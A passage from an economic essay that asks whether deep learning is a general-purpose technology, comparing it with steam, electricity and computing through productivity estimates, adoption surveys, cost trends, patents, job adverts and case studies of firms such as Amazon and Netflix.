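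At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with a large electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The shafts, belts and machines stayed where they were. Such a mill could save some fuel, but as Devine points out in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, energy for driving machinery was usually only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. A factory that spent 3 percent of its costs on energy and saved a quarter of that would cut its total costs by only 0.75 percent.

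During the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with a smaller motor and a short shaft. They could then shut down one department while another worked overtime, and put workshops where a main shaft would not easily reach. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory in Middletown, Connecticut, had six wings at right angles to the main building. A safe manufacturer in Massachusetts estimated that its new plant used 20 to 25 percent less coal than its old one, although the short shafts still wasted a good deal of power.

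The remaining step was to give every machine its own motor, which the engineer C. E. Emery called an "extreme view" in 1895. A sensible objection was that separate motors often needed five to seven times as much total capacity as a shared one. Each had to be large enough for its own machine's peak demand, while a group of machines could share a fairly small motor because they seldom all needed full power at once.

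Manufacturers who tried electric drive found that it had larger benefits than saving power. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, would have installed it even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. Without heavy shafts overhead, a firm could put up a lighter, single-storey building. It could arrange the machines so that materials moved through without doubling back, and alter one department while the others kept working. Materials moved faster, so the same equipment produced more.

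None of this was profitable while a firm still had a serviceable factory built around shafts. David and Wright (1999) add in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when regional power companies cut their prices relative to other prices. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave many firms a reason to build new plants. Electric motors accounted for 5 percent of the capacity driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

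Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. In the figures Devine uses, output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the next ten years. Acceleration across so many industries suggests a common cause, such as a new source of power, more than a series of unrelated inventions.

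Changes in the labour market were another common cause. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and kept their workers for longer. David and Wright think that the new factories and the new labour practices reinforced each other. By comparing industries, they estimated that separate motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing's total factor productivity growth in the 1920s, about half of the 4.8-point acceleration that Crafts estimates.

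Manufacturing was about 30 percent of the economy, so 2.4 points there came to roughly 0.7 points for the whole economy. Crafts counted this as a spillover in the growth accounts and estimated electricity's total contribution at 0.98 points a year for 1919–29. Without the spillover, it would have been about 0.3. Most of electricity's contribution in its best decade therefore came from the spillover, which estimates for other technologies usually omit.

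### Solow's remark and the computer boom

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), economists were soon treating this as the leading puzzle of the period. American labour productivity outside farming grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, by 1.3 percent from 1972 to 1988 and, on the figures available in 1998, by only 0.8 percent from 1988 to 1996.

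Some economists thought the statistics omitted improvements, while others thought enthusiasts had oversold the computer. David thought the gains were real but would take decades, as they had with electricity, because firms needed new equipment, skills and forms of organisation before they could benefit from computers. He also warned that the gains were not guaranteed, since firms might spend heavily on arrangements that proved useless.

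The economist Daniel Sichel's simpler answer was that there were not yet enough computers. Between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year and earned about 0.9 percent of national income. Software grew by about 15 percent a year and earned 0.7 percent. Together they contributed (0.009 × 17) + (0.007 × 15) = 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth. David accepted that this might explain why computers had added little, but objected that it did not explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed.

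Crafts also counted communications equipment and included the productivity gains of the companies making all this equipment. The table uses the 2004 article's estimates, which Crafts derived from work by Sichel and Stephen Oliner. The row for everything else shows the remaining labour productivity growth.

| Points a year, United States | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
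| Productivity gains in making it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

On these figures, information technology already accounted for half of labour productivity growth when Solow made his remark. Crafts concluded that the real paradox was why economists had expected so much so soon. The table also shows that information technology accounted for all of the later acceleration, since the contribution of everything else hardly changed.

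Growth averaged 2.8 percent a year over the whole boom, from 1995 to 2004, according to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. It then fell to 1.3 percent a year between 2005 and 2016, for reasons economists still dispute. The boom lasted about a decade, much like the manufacturing surge of the 1920s.

It is less certain that computers produced spillovers like those of the electric motor. In 2001 Crafts reported that total factor productivity growth outside the making of information technology had more than doubled, from 0.51 percent a year in 1974–95 to 1.13 percent in 1996–2000. He thought spillovers might explain a significant part of the increase. The 2004 article, which used revised data and added the recession year 2001, put a similar measure at only 0.47 points for 1996–2001, lower than in the early 1990s. The two measures are not exactly comparable, but the apparent surge had largely disappeared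 within three years, which is a reason for caution about any productivity boom still under way.

### Which effect was largest?

Crafts estimates that information technology contributed more to growth than electricity did, and that both contributed far more than steam. Information technology's lead over steam is fairly secure, because even with a generous allowance of 0.22 percentage points for spillovers, steam contributed less than 0.5 points a year in 1830–60, while information technology contributed about 0.7 before 1990.

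Information technology's lead over electricity is doubtful. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, so a computer that costs the same but runs twice as fast counts as more capital. Nobody has made such adjustments for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts calculates that the adjustments raise information technology's contribution by a little less than 0.2 points a year. Without them, its contribution before 1995 would be close to electricity's average of 0.56 points for 1899–1929. For the late 1990s, the economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated a contribution of only 1.07 points, about the same as electricity's in the 1920s. However, the comparison favors electricity in one respect, because only the electricity figure includes spillovers.

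If deep learning added one percentage point a year to American labour productivity growth, it would match electricity's peak contribution. After a decade, labour productivity would be about 10 percent higher than it would have been otherwise.

### Counting from the invention

The delays are easier to compare if each technology has a starting date. Crafts dates steam from Watt's engine and electricity from the opening of the first commercial power stations in 1882. For computers, one reasonable choice is 1971, when Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor.

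| Technology | Starting date | Period of largest contribution | Years from start to that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769 | 1850–70 | 81 |
| Electricity, United States | 1882 | 1919–29 | 37 |
| Information technology, United States | 1971 | 1996–2001 | 25 |

Whether the delay shrinks with each technology depends on the starting dates chosen. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines had been pumping water out of mines since 1712, which would make steam's delay 138 years. The first general-purpose electronic computer was running by 1945, which would make the delay for computers 51 years, longer than electricity's. Kishtainy is right that computing paid off much sooner than steam, but it was quicker than electricity only if one counts from a date later than 1945.

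The choice of start date matters even more for AI, because the possible dates are up to 64 years apart. The last column of this table gives the year when electricity, counted from 1882, was as old as AI is in 2026.

| Starting date for AI | Event | Age in 2026 | Electricity at that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron, a single-layer network | 68 | 1950 |
| 1986 | A paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularises backpropagation | 40 | 1922 |
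| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest | 14 | 1896 |
| 2017 | Google researchers introduce the transformer | 9 | 1891 |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 4 | 1886 |

If AI follows the same timeline as electricity, someone who dates it from 1986 would expect it to be in the middle of its great productivity surge by now, and would treat weak figures as evidence against it. Someone who dates it from 2012 would expect very little, since electric motors drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery in 1896. With a start in 2022, there would be almost nothing to measure, since in late 1886 only about 250 of Frank Sprague's motors, the first reliable ones of more than one horsepower, were at work in American cities.

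A fair comparison should start every technology at the same kind of event. Commercial supply of electricity began in 1882, but Michael Faraday had built a simple generator in 1831. The perceptron was a laboratory demonstration, so it belongs with Faraday's generator. In 1899, 68 years after that generator, electric motors drove about 5 percent of factory machinery. Comparing laboratory dates therefore gives almost the same answer as comparing 1882 with 2012, and AI is not late by either comparison.

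For deep learning as a whole, 2012 is the best match for 1882, although banks were already paying for a cheque-reading network in the 1990s. The case for a later date is stronger for language models, because Baily and colleagues treat the transformer as the breakthrough behind generative AI, and few people outside the field had used such a model before ChatGPT. But the date has to be fixed before looking at the productivity figures. Otherwise the start could be moved from 2012 to 2017 and then to 2022 each time the gains failed to appear, and the comparison could never be proved wrong.

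Crafts expected AI to produce economic gains faster than steam or electricity did. University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021) cites better science, more spending on research, and capital markets that finance new technology more readily as the reasons. If so, computers are a better benchmark for deep learning than electric motors, and a more demanding one. In 1985, fourteen years after the microprocessor appeared, the United States was in the middle of a period when information technology added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Part of that came from telephone equipment and older computer designs, so the figure overstates the microprocessor's effect. Even so, by this standard deep learning should already be making a measurable contribution to growth, whether or not overall productivity growth has risen.

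## Has deep learning spread, improved and prompted other inventions as a general-purpose technology should?

Deep learning has improved at least as quickly as a general-purpose technology should. AI has users in every sector of the American economy, but most use it lightly, and the evidence that it has prompted inventions in other industries is patchy. The case is stronger for language models than for the deep learning of the 2010s, mainly because far more people use them.

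### Spread before language models

In 2018 the US Census Bureau surveyed 850,000 firms about their use of new technology. McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AI Adoption in America* that fewer than 6 percent used any of five kinds: automated guided vehicles, machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing and voice recognition. Machine learning was only one of the five, which helps to explain why Vannuccini and Prytkova's figure, under 3 percent, was lower.

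The 6 percent figure is probably too high as a measure of deep learning, because the list includes older technology such as automated guided vehicles, some of which just follow a wire or a painted line along a warehouse floor. But the figure also leaves out firms that benefit from somebody else's neural network. A café that takes card payments gets some protection from the card company's fraud-detection software, but its owner is unlikely to report using AI. Consumers often don't realise they are using AI either. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a poll from late 2024 in which about 99 percent of Americans used a product with AI features every week, such as a navigation app, but only 36 percent realised that these products used AI.

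Large firms were far more likely than small ones to use AI in 2018. *AI Adoption in America* puts the share of firms using AI at just over 18 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, and Brookings reports that it was above 50 percent among firms with more than 5,000 employees. Some firms in every sector used AI, with manufacturing and information in the lead, and AI users tended to have cloud computing or robots as well. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's first mark of a general-purpose technology is only the "potential for pervasive use". Deep learning arguably had that potential by 2018, even though most firms were not using it.

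### Counting firms, workers or hours

By late 2026, 25.0 percent of American workplaces used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is roughly four times the 2018 figure, but the two come from different surveys, and the Bureau changed the later one in November 2025. It had been asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its adverts could therefore be counted under the new question but not the old one.

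Baily and colleagues gave the Bureau's figure as roughly 9 percent in mid-2025. Baily, Byrne and colleagues' 2026 update, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, put it at about 17 percent in March 2026. Some of that jump must come from the new wording. The later rise to 25 percent is easier to trust, although the 17 percent refers to firms and the 25 percent to individual workplaces.

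The consultancy McKinsey reports much higher figures, 72 percent in 2024 and 88 percent in November 2025. Its respondents come mainly from large corporations, and it does not weight their answers to match the economy as a whole. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to big companies but not to the typical business.

Surveys of employees produce different figures again. The table compares Lichtenberg's figure with results for August 2026 from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

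| Measure, United States, 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces that use AI | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% | Gallup |
| Employees who use it daily | 16% | Gallup |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 40.5% | Harvard University |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | Harvard University |

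All of these can be true at once. Suppose an economy has ten firms, one with 55 employees and nine with 5 each. Only the large firm uses AI, and 20 of its employees each use it for 10 hours of a 40-hour week. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, 55 percent of workers work for a firm that uses it, 20 percent of workers use it themselves, and they use it for 5 percent of all hours worked in the economy.

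The real surveys also define AI use more loosely for employees than for firms. Someone who asked a chatbot three questions last year counts among Gallup's 53 percent. Baily and colleagues add that senior managers may not know how much their staff use AI. Small changes in a question's wording also affect the results a great deal. The Pew Research Center found that 21 percent of workers used AI for at least some of their work in September 2025, while Gallup's broader question had produced a figure of 45 percent a month earlier.

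Working hours are the closest measure of how much of the economy's work involves AI, but they don't capture software that runs unattended. A fraud-detection network checks payments without taking up anyone's working hours, and a language model that completes a long programming task on its own takes up few. The 5.3 percent figure also excludes non-generative AI, so it understates the spread of deep learning as a whole.

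None of these counts measures whether users benefit. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Six years later, adopters without a large local pool of health-technology workers had substantially higher costs and little benefit, though a survey would still have counted them as users.

### Growing use, mostly light

Gallup found that 21 percent of employees used AI at work at least occasionally in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives 45 percent for August 2025, compared with 53 percent a year later. Daily use rose from 10 to 16 percent over the same year, a faster proportional increase but from a low base.

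Harvard's tracker shows less progress. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025 and 45.2 percent in May 2026. The share then fell to 40.5 percent in August. The share of working hours spent using generative AI fell from 6.3 to 5.3 percent between May and August. AI use at work is unlikely to have fallen by a sixth in three months, so at least part of the change is probably sampling error. But the tracker also shows no clear growth since November, which is a reason not to rely on Gallup alone.

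The gap in AI use between large and small firms seems to have narrowed. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32 percent weighted by employment. The share of firms had roughly tripled since 2018, while the weighted share had not quite doubled. The survey questions differ, but the pattern makes sense because a chatbot subscription costs a small firm much less than a robot or a team of data scientists. Growth has since slowed among firms with fewer than ten employees, according to Lichtenberg.

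AI use still varies widely by industry. In August 2026, 44 percent of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services. In the other seven industries that Gallup tracks, the share ranged from 8 to 17 percent. Such unevenness is not unusual for a general-purpose technology, since steam power was still concentrated in a few industries in 1870.

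Workers who do the same job also differ in whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked AI use to detailed occupations and tasks and called adoption "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI across many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey in which 55 percent of workers did not use AI even once a month. The 9 percent who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

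The internet spread in a similar way. Agrawal and colleagues return to a study of internet use at 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. Workplaces in big cities were more likely to have advanced applications, such as software for managing a whole company's operations, which took a lot of expertise to install. Email and web browsing took little expertise and were slightly more common in small towns and rural areas, where cheap communication was worth more. Asking a chatbot to draft a letter also takes little expertise, while rebuilding a claims department around a language model takes a lot, as the advanced software did. The first kind of use can reach half the workforce in a few years while the second remains uncommon.

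Generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, according to Harvard's tracker. It spread faster partly because most people who tried ChatGPT already had a device and an internet connection and could start the same day, whereas employers had to buy each worker a personal computer and often provide training.

### Better and cheaper

Of the three criteria, deep learning best meets improvement. In the 2010s the main evidence was greater accuracy, such as falling error rates in the ImageNet contest. Economists need more evidence than that, because developers can raise accuracy by buying more equipment. Baily and colleagues point out that productivity rises only if people get more from the same inputs. OpenAI's language models grew from 117 million weights in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, so some of their progress came from spending more.

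Computing did become much cheaper, though. According to Baily and colleagues' 2026 update, a $349 graphics card could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 card could do 15.1 trillion in 2024. The price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about 59 in those 17 years, or roughly 21 percent a year. (They give 24 percent, which is the same decline as a continuously compounded rate.) The period includes both the ImageNet years and the first language models.

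Algorithms improved faster than chips. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months through 2024, a fall of almost two-thirds each year.

The research group Epoch AI (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which reflects all the sources of progress combined. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, it estimates that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 750-fold fall is well above the average rate, which would give about a 47-fold fall over 18 months.

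Even the average rate is very fast by historical standards. The cost of steam power for a Manchester mill fell fivefold between 1830 and 1910. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of AI would fall as much in less than eight months. Deep learning clearly kept improving, but these figures can't show whether it improved faster in the 2010s or afterwards, because the ImageNet figures measure accuracy and Epoch AI's measure cost.

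A lower price for reaching a given test score does not necessarily make work cheaper. It helps a firm most when last year's performance was already good enough for the job. If the firm needs the newest model, its bills may not fall at all, since some recent models use more computing on each question to give better answers. And in the clinic described in the first section, making the diagnosis free would not have saved any more time.

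Investment shows some of the feedback that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. Companies' AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Lichtenberg. Much of this spending is based on expected demand. Baily and colleagues warn that investors cannot easily reverse spending on data centres and power stations, and that similar forecasts have sometimes been wrong at great cost.

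### Papers, patents and job adverts

Nobody can directly count the inventions that a technology prompts, so researchers look for other evidence of them. Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that research on AI adoption tends to rely on indirect measures such as patents, academic papers and job descriptions. Most tests of whether deep learning is a general-purpose technology use the same measures.

In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2019) selected about 134,000 computer science and machine learning papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before journal publication. Without a preset list of keywords, an algorithm grouped words that tended to occur together in the papers' abstracts into 28 topics. Two topics contained terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning". About 15,000 papers used enough of these terms to count as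 deep learning.

The researchers then applied three tests:

- Growth: deep learning's share of the papers rose from 3 percent before 2012 to 15 percent afterwards.
- Generality: its share rose in virtually every branch of computer science, and most of all in those that build AI methods or work with material such as images.
- Impact: in most branches, deep learning made up a larger share of the most-cited quarter of papers than of all papers.

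Klinger and colleagues conclude that their results support the view that deep learning is a general-purpose technology. The results are good evidence that one method spread widely through a science within a few years, but they are less useful for judging industry. Growth in the number of papers measures researchers' interest, not better performance, and a method can spread from computer vision to robotics without being used by any farm or bank. Klinger and colleagues also acknowledge that citations may reflect attention more than new inventions.

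The economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern used keywords to track AI in papers and in patents, which are closer to industry. Their patent analysis showed AI spreading into fields as varied as structural biology, transport and imaging, according to DeSantis (2024) in *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?*. But the result depends on what researchers count as deep learning. Klinger and colleagues point out that the keyword study put computer vision outside deep learning, whereas their own method found it to be one of the main applications.

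In their 2026 update, Baily and colleagues use the US patent office's index of AI-related patents. The index began to climb in 2018, was soon 50 percent higher, and has been roughly flat since 2019. Patents in language, vision, speech and knowledge processing rose further. Baily and colleagues connect the rise with the transformer of 2017, but earlier deep learning is a more likely cause. Patent offices usually take a couple of years to grant a patent, so many of those granted in 2018 must have been applied for before the transformer existed. The plateau since 2019 also gives little sign so far of a new wave of invention after ChatGPT.

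A weak patent record would not be strong evidence against deep learning being a general-purpose technology either. Electricity did badly in Moser and Nicholas's patent test because inventors took it for granted. A hospital that reorganises its appointments around an AI note-taker has invented something useful but probably has nothing to patent.

Job adverts can reveal changes that firms never patent. Each one lists the skills an employer wants and usually makes the industry clear, and employers publish them years before any effect could appear in productivity figures. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used online adverts to compare machine learning with other emerging technologies. They found that a cluster of machine learning and related data science technologies was relatively likely to be general-purpose. The comparison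 is the study's main strength, because almost any fashionable technology looks impressive when examined alone. Klinger and colleagues did not apply their three tests to a rival technology.

In more recent job adverts, demand for AI skills appears to be growing but uneven. In 2025 Baily and colleagues estimated that 1 to 4 percent of American job adverts mentioned AI, depending on how broadly they defined the skills. The share had risen around 2017, well before ChatGPT. By May 2026 it was 7 percent across all sectors and 31 percent in the information sector, where it had been 10 percent in 2021.

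Job adverts are also an imperfect measure. An employer can ask for AI skills because competitors do, and a vacancy does not show that the firm has invented anything. Adverts may also miss much of the use of language models, since a secretary needs no special qualification to use a chatbot. They were probably a better guide in the 2010s, when a firm usually had to hire specialists to use deep learning at all.

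### What users have invented so far

The third mark, prompting other inventions, depends most on inventions by the industries that use a technology. Baily and colleagues' main examples come from the technology's suppliers, mostly software companies and some developers of the models. They count ChatGPT as an innovation that followed from OpenAI's language models, along with programming assistants, robot-control software and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. These are real inventions, but they are closer to better electric motors than to the new layouts that factories adopted to take advantage of electricity.

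In banking, JPMorgan Chase adopted software to review contracts and in 2017 reported saving 360,000 hours of work by lawyers and loan officers. Engineers have designed an assistant for the people who balance supply and demand on electricity grids. In health care, programs turn conversations with patients into clinical notes. These examples suggest a wide range of possible uses but don't show how common those uses are.

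Surveys of employees give a rough idea of how much firms have reorganised. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, only 14 percent of people whose organisations had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. In August, just 26 percent of all employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in how much they collaborate.

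This looks rather like the textile mill at Taftville, which installed electric motors but kept its old layout. The comparison is imperfect, because employees may not see changes elsewhere in their company, and some who do may choose a weaker answer than "strongly agree". Even so, if firms had redesigned their work on a large scale, more than one employee in seven would probably have noticed.

### Four ways to classify AI

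Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI is a new general-purpose technology, an extension of computing, part of data science or none of these. They argue that each general-purpose technology makes something particular cheaper. Steam provided power, and the internet made communication cheaper. AI reduces the cost of prediction, which they define in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. A fraud detector fills in whether a payment is genuine, and a language model fills in the next word.

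If so, AI has a benefit distinct from the cheap arithmetic that computers brought, which supports treating it as a new general-purpose technology. But the argument is not decisive, because identifying what a technology is good for does not show how large its effects will be. Agrawal and colleagues note that one can describe blockchain in the same way, as a fall in the cost of verification, although it is not widely regarded as general-purpose.

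Plenty of evidence also supports treating AI as an extension of computing. Deep learning needs the same chips, networks and stores of data as other software. Firms that used AI in 2018 often already had cloud computing, and language models spread quickly partly because workers already had computers. The economist Timothy Bresnahan, whom Baily and colleagues cite, observed that early AI was concentrated in firms that had been digital from the start, where it often replaced an older program or took on a new task without much reorganisation.

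However, Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of general-purpose technologies, adapted from the 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, that includes the railway as well as the steam engine, and the internet as well as the computer. By that standard, AI could be both an offshoot of computing and a general-purpose technology.

The job-advert study by Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis fits best with the idea that machine learning is one part of data science. This describes the 2010s well. An online shop that wanted to recommend products needed records of past purchases, people to clean and organise them, and a way to test the results, as well as a neural network. The idea describes language models less well, because a shopkeeper can ask a chatbot to write a letter to a supplier without having any data. The developer has already collected the text and trained the model.

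The remaining possibility is that AI isn't a general-purpose technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova argued this on the grounds that adoption was low, but their argument is much weaker now that a quarter of American workplaces use AI. The economist Robert Gordon argues that no later innovation will match the gains that railways, cars and electricity brought between 1870 and 1970. DeSantis, who concludes that AI is already a general-purpose technology, treats Gordon as a leading opponent of that view. But Gordon's argument is mainly about the size of the gains, and a technology could spread, improve and prompt other inventions while still doing less than electricity did.

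We would expect wide use, rapid improvement and further inventions whether AI is a new general-purpose technology or the latest stage of computing, so better adoption figures will not show which it is. They can help rule out the view that AI is neither, provided there is also growing evidence that its users are making inventions of their own.

### The case for generative AI

Baily and colleagues argue in detail in a 2025 paper that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. They set aside older forms of AI because those are already in use and economists can in principle measure their effects. Most of generative AI's effect is still to come, so they infer how long its benefits might last from the kind of invention it is.

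As evidence of spread, the paper cites research on job descriptions, which suggests that AI could help with a broad range of tasks, and rapid adoption in some occupations. By mid-2023, 92 percent of American programmers were using AI tools, and 69 percent of graphic designers and illustrators used generative AI that year. Those figures come from GitHub and Adobe, which sell such tools, so they may be too high. The paper also reports that about a third of electricity companies were trying out generative AI in customer service. The Census Bureau's figure was only about 9 percent at the time, and the growth since then has strengthened this part of the paper's case.

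As evidence that deep learning has improved, the 2025 paper describes better training methods, smaller models that perform well for their size, and ways of adapting one model to many specialised jobs. The evidence of improvement was already strong, and Epoch AI's later estimate strengthens it.

Their case for further inventions relies more on future possibilities. They describe design software that generates many valid versions of a product instead of one, factories that use simulated data to predict when machines will fail, and companies that share data across departments. Some firms do these things, but the paper does not measure how many. Baily and colleagues themselves write in 2026 that it is "an open question" whether the necessary reorganisation will happen.

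Their overall verdict became slightly more cautious between the two versions. In 2025 they found "substantial evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. The 2026 abstract calls the evidence "suggestive", and the conclusion says there is strong evidence that generative AI has the potential to be one. The weaker wording fits the record better. If people go on using language models mainly to write and search faster, the result could be a one-off gain, like the light bulb's. A longer-lasting effect, like the dynamo's, would also require firms to invent new ways of working, and so far few employees report seeing them.

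## Which industries did deep learning change in the 2010s, and which predicted changes were late?

Internet companies gained the most from deep learning in the 2010s. They used it to decide which search results, products, posts and adverts to show each person, and to let people talk to their devices. In other industries it usually improved one step of the work, such as spotting fraudulent payments. Forecasters expected it to replace large numbers of drivers, call-centre workers and radiologists. By the mid-2020s the United States had more lorry drivers, customer service representatives and radiologists than a decade earlier, although driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several cities.

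### Matching people with products

Timothy Bresnahan, who helped to introduce the term "general-purpose technology", identified two kinds of AI that companies already used on a large scale in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021). These uses bring in hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. One is matching consumers with products. Google predicts which website a person wants, Facebook which post will hold their attention, Amazon what they might buy and Netflix what they might watch. The other is user interfaces, such as Alexa and Siri, which turn speech into instructions for a computer.

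Bresnahan writes about AI in general, and deep learning was not responsible for all of the change. Amazon was already recommending books in the late 1990s with simpler statistics. In 2015 two Netflix executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, estimated that recommendations influenced about 80 percent of viewing hours. Netflix engineers later wrote that deep learning at first hardly beat their well-tuned older methods, and clearly outperformed them only once it was given many more kinds of data. At these companies, deep learning improved a business that already worked. It mattered more for speech interfaces, because the older systems made too many mistakes for everyday use.

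In *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2020) draw on Bresnahan's work to give two reasons Amazon could use better predictions immediately. First, recommendations are modular, so a better one changes what the customer sees without changing payment, packing or delivery. Second, the stakes are low, because the customer makes the final decision and can ignore a bad suggestion in a second. Google, Facebook and Amazon also already had the data and could change their own procedures quickly.

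In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology), Bresnahan (2024) expects a growth boom if comparable uses spread throughout the economy. But every route to that requires firms to rebuild themselves around digital systems, which the early users did not have to do.

### Why other firms could not copy them

Agrawal and colleagues turned the point about modularity into a small model. One manager receives a prediction, and K − 1 other people make decisions that have to fit with the manager's. They cannot communicate, so they all plan for the manager's usual choice. If the prediction favours something unusual, following it gains α. But it also spoils the fit with every other decision. Each fit is worth γ, and q is the chance that the other person knows how to achieve it. The manager should ignore the prediction when

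α ≤ q(K − 1)γ

Suppose that an unusual order would gain a retailer £10,000, that each fit is worth £4,000, and that q is 0.9. If one other department is involved, the expected loss is £3,600, so the prediction is worth following. If four others are involved, the expected loss is £14,400, so the manager should place the usual order.

The condition does not depend on how likely the system is to identify the right choice, so a more accurate system is no more useful to this retailer until its departments find a way to coordinate. Agrawal and colleagues get a different result when there are several risky alternatives and a good prediction helps everyone settle on the right one. In that case, closely connected organisations gain the most. The researchers give the example of an Amazon so sure of its predictions that it ships goods before customers order them, which would mean redesigning its deliveries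 and returns.

Better predictions can cause conflict in hospitals. The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used data from 246,265 emergency visits to build a system that predicted heart attacks better than doctors. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test for about $4,000 or go straight to an invasive examination of the arteries for about $28,000. Using illustrative costs and benefits, Agrawal and colleagues calculate that doctors and managers agree on the stress test when the risk is 15 percent and on the invasive examination when it is 99 percent. At 50 percent, doctors still prefer to start with the stress test, but managers do not. A system that moves many patients into the 50 percent group could therefore cause a dispute about who decides, and managers might prefer not to buy it.

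Getting data is another obstacle. At a 2024 panel, transcribed in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the economist Carol Corrado said that a firm can copy a competitor's software almost for free but has to collect its own data. Bresnahan told the same panel that AI use was "extremely deep and extremely narrow", and counted only a couple of dozen companies with stunning commercial applications.

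### Were workers replaced?

Bresnahan finds that matching systems and user interfaces did not replace workers task by task. Amazon's recommendation engine took no task from employees, because none had ever chosen a separate home page for each visitor. Amazon was applying more computing equipment to a task that computers already did, which economists call capital deepening. Where replacement happens, one whole system replaces another, as when an online shop with few sales staff takes customers from high-street shops with many. Bresnahan argues that this happens at least as much because of what the new system offers customers as because of its lower costs.

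Even his main examples include exceptions. The Gradient's *The Economics of AI Today* notes that Amazon laid off its book reviewers when it adopted automatic recommendations. Agrawal and colleagues describe speech recognition replacing the people who typed up radiologists' dictated reports. This is task-by-task replacement, and it was easy because the radiologist could see and correct any mistake.

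Wider evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025), which measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks. The effect on an occupation also depends on whether the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, since workers may then be able to spend more time on the others. Bresnahan's account seems right for the largest applications of the 2010s, but too strong as a general rule for AI.

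### Profits from moving sales around

A matching system can earn a great deal without adding much to national output. Suppose a shoe shop pays Google £10 for an advert that wins it a sale from a rival. Before advertising costs, the sale adds £50 to the output of whichever shop makes it. Google's output rises by £10 and the first shop's by £40, while the rival's falls by £50, so total output does not change.

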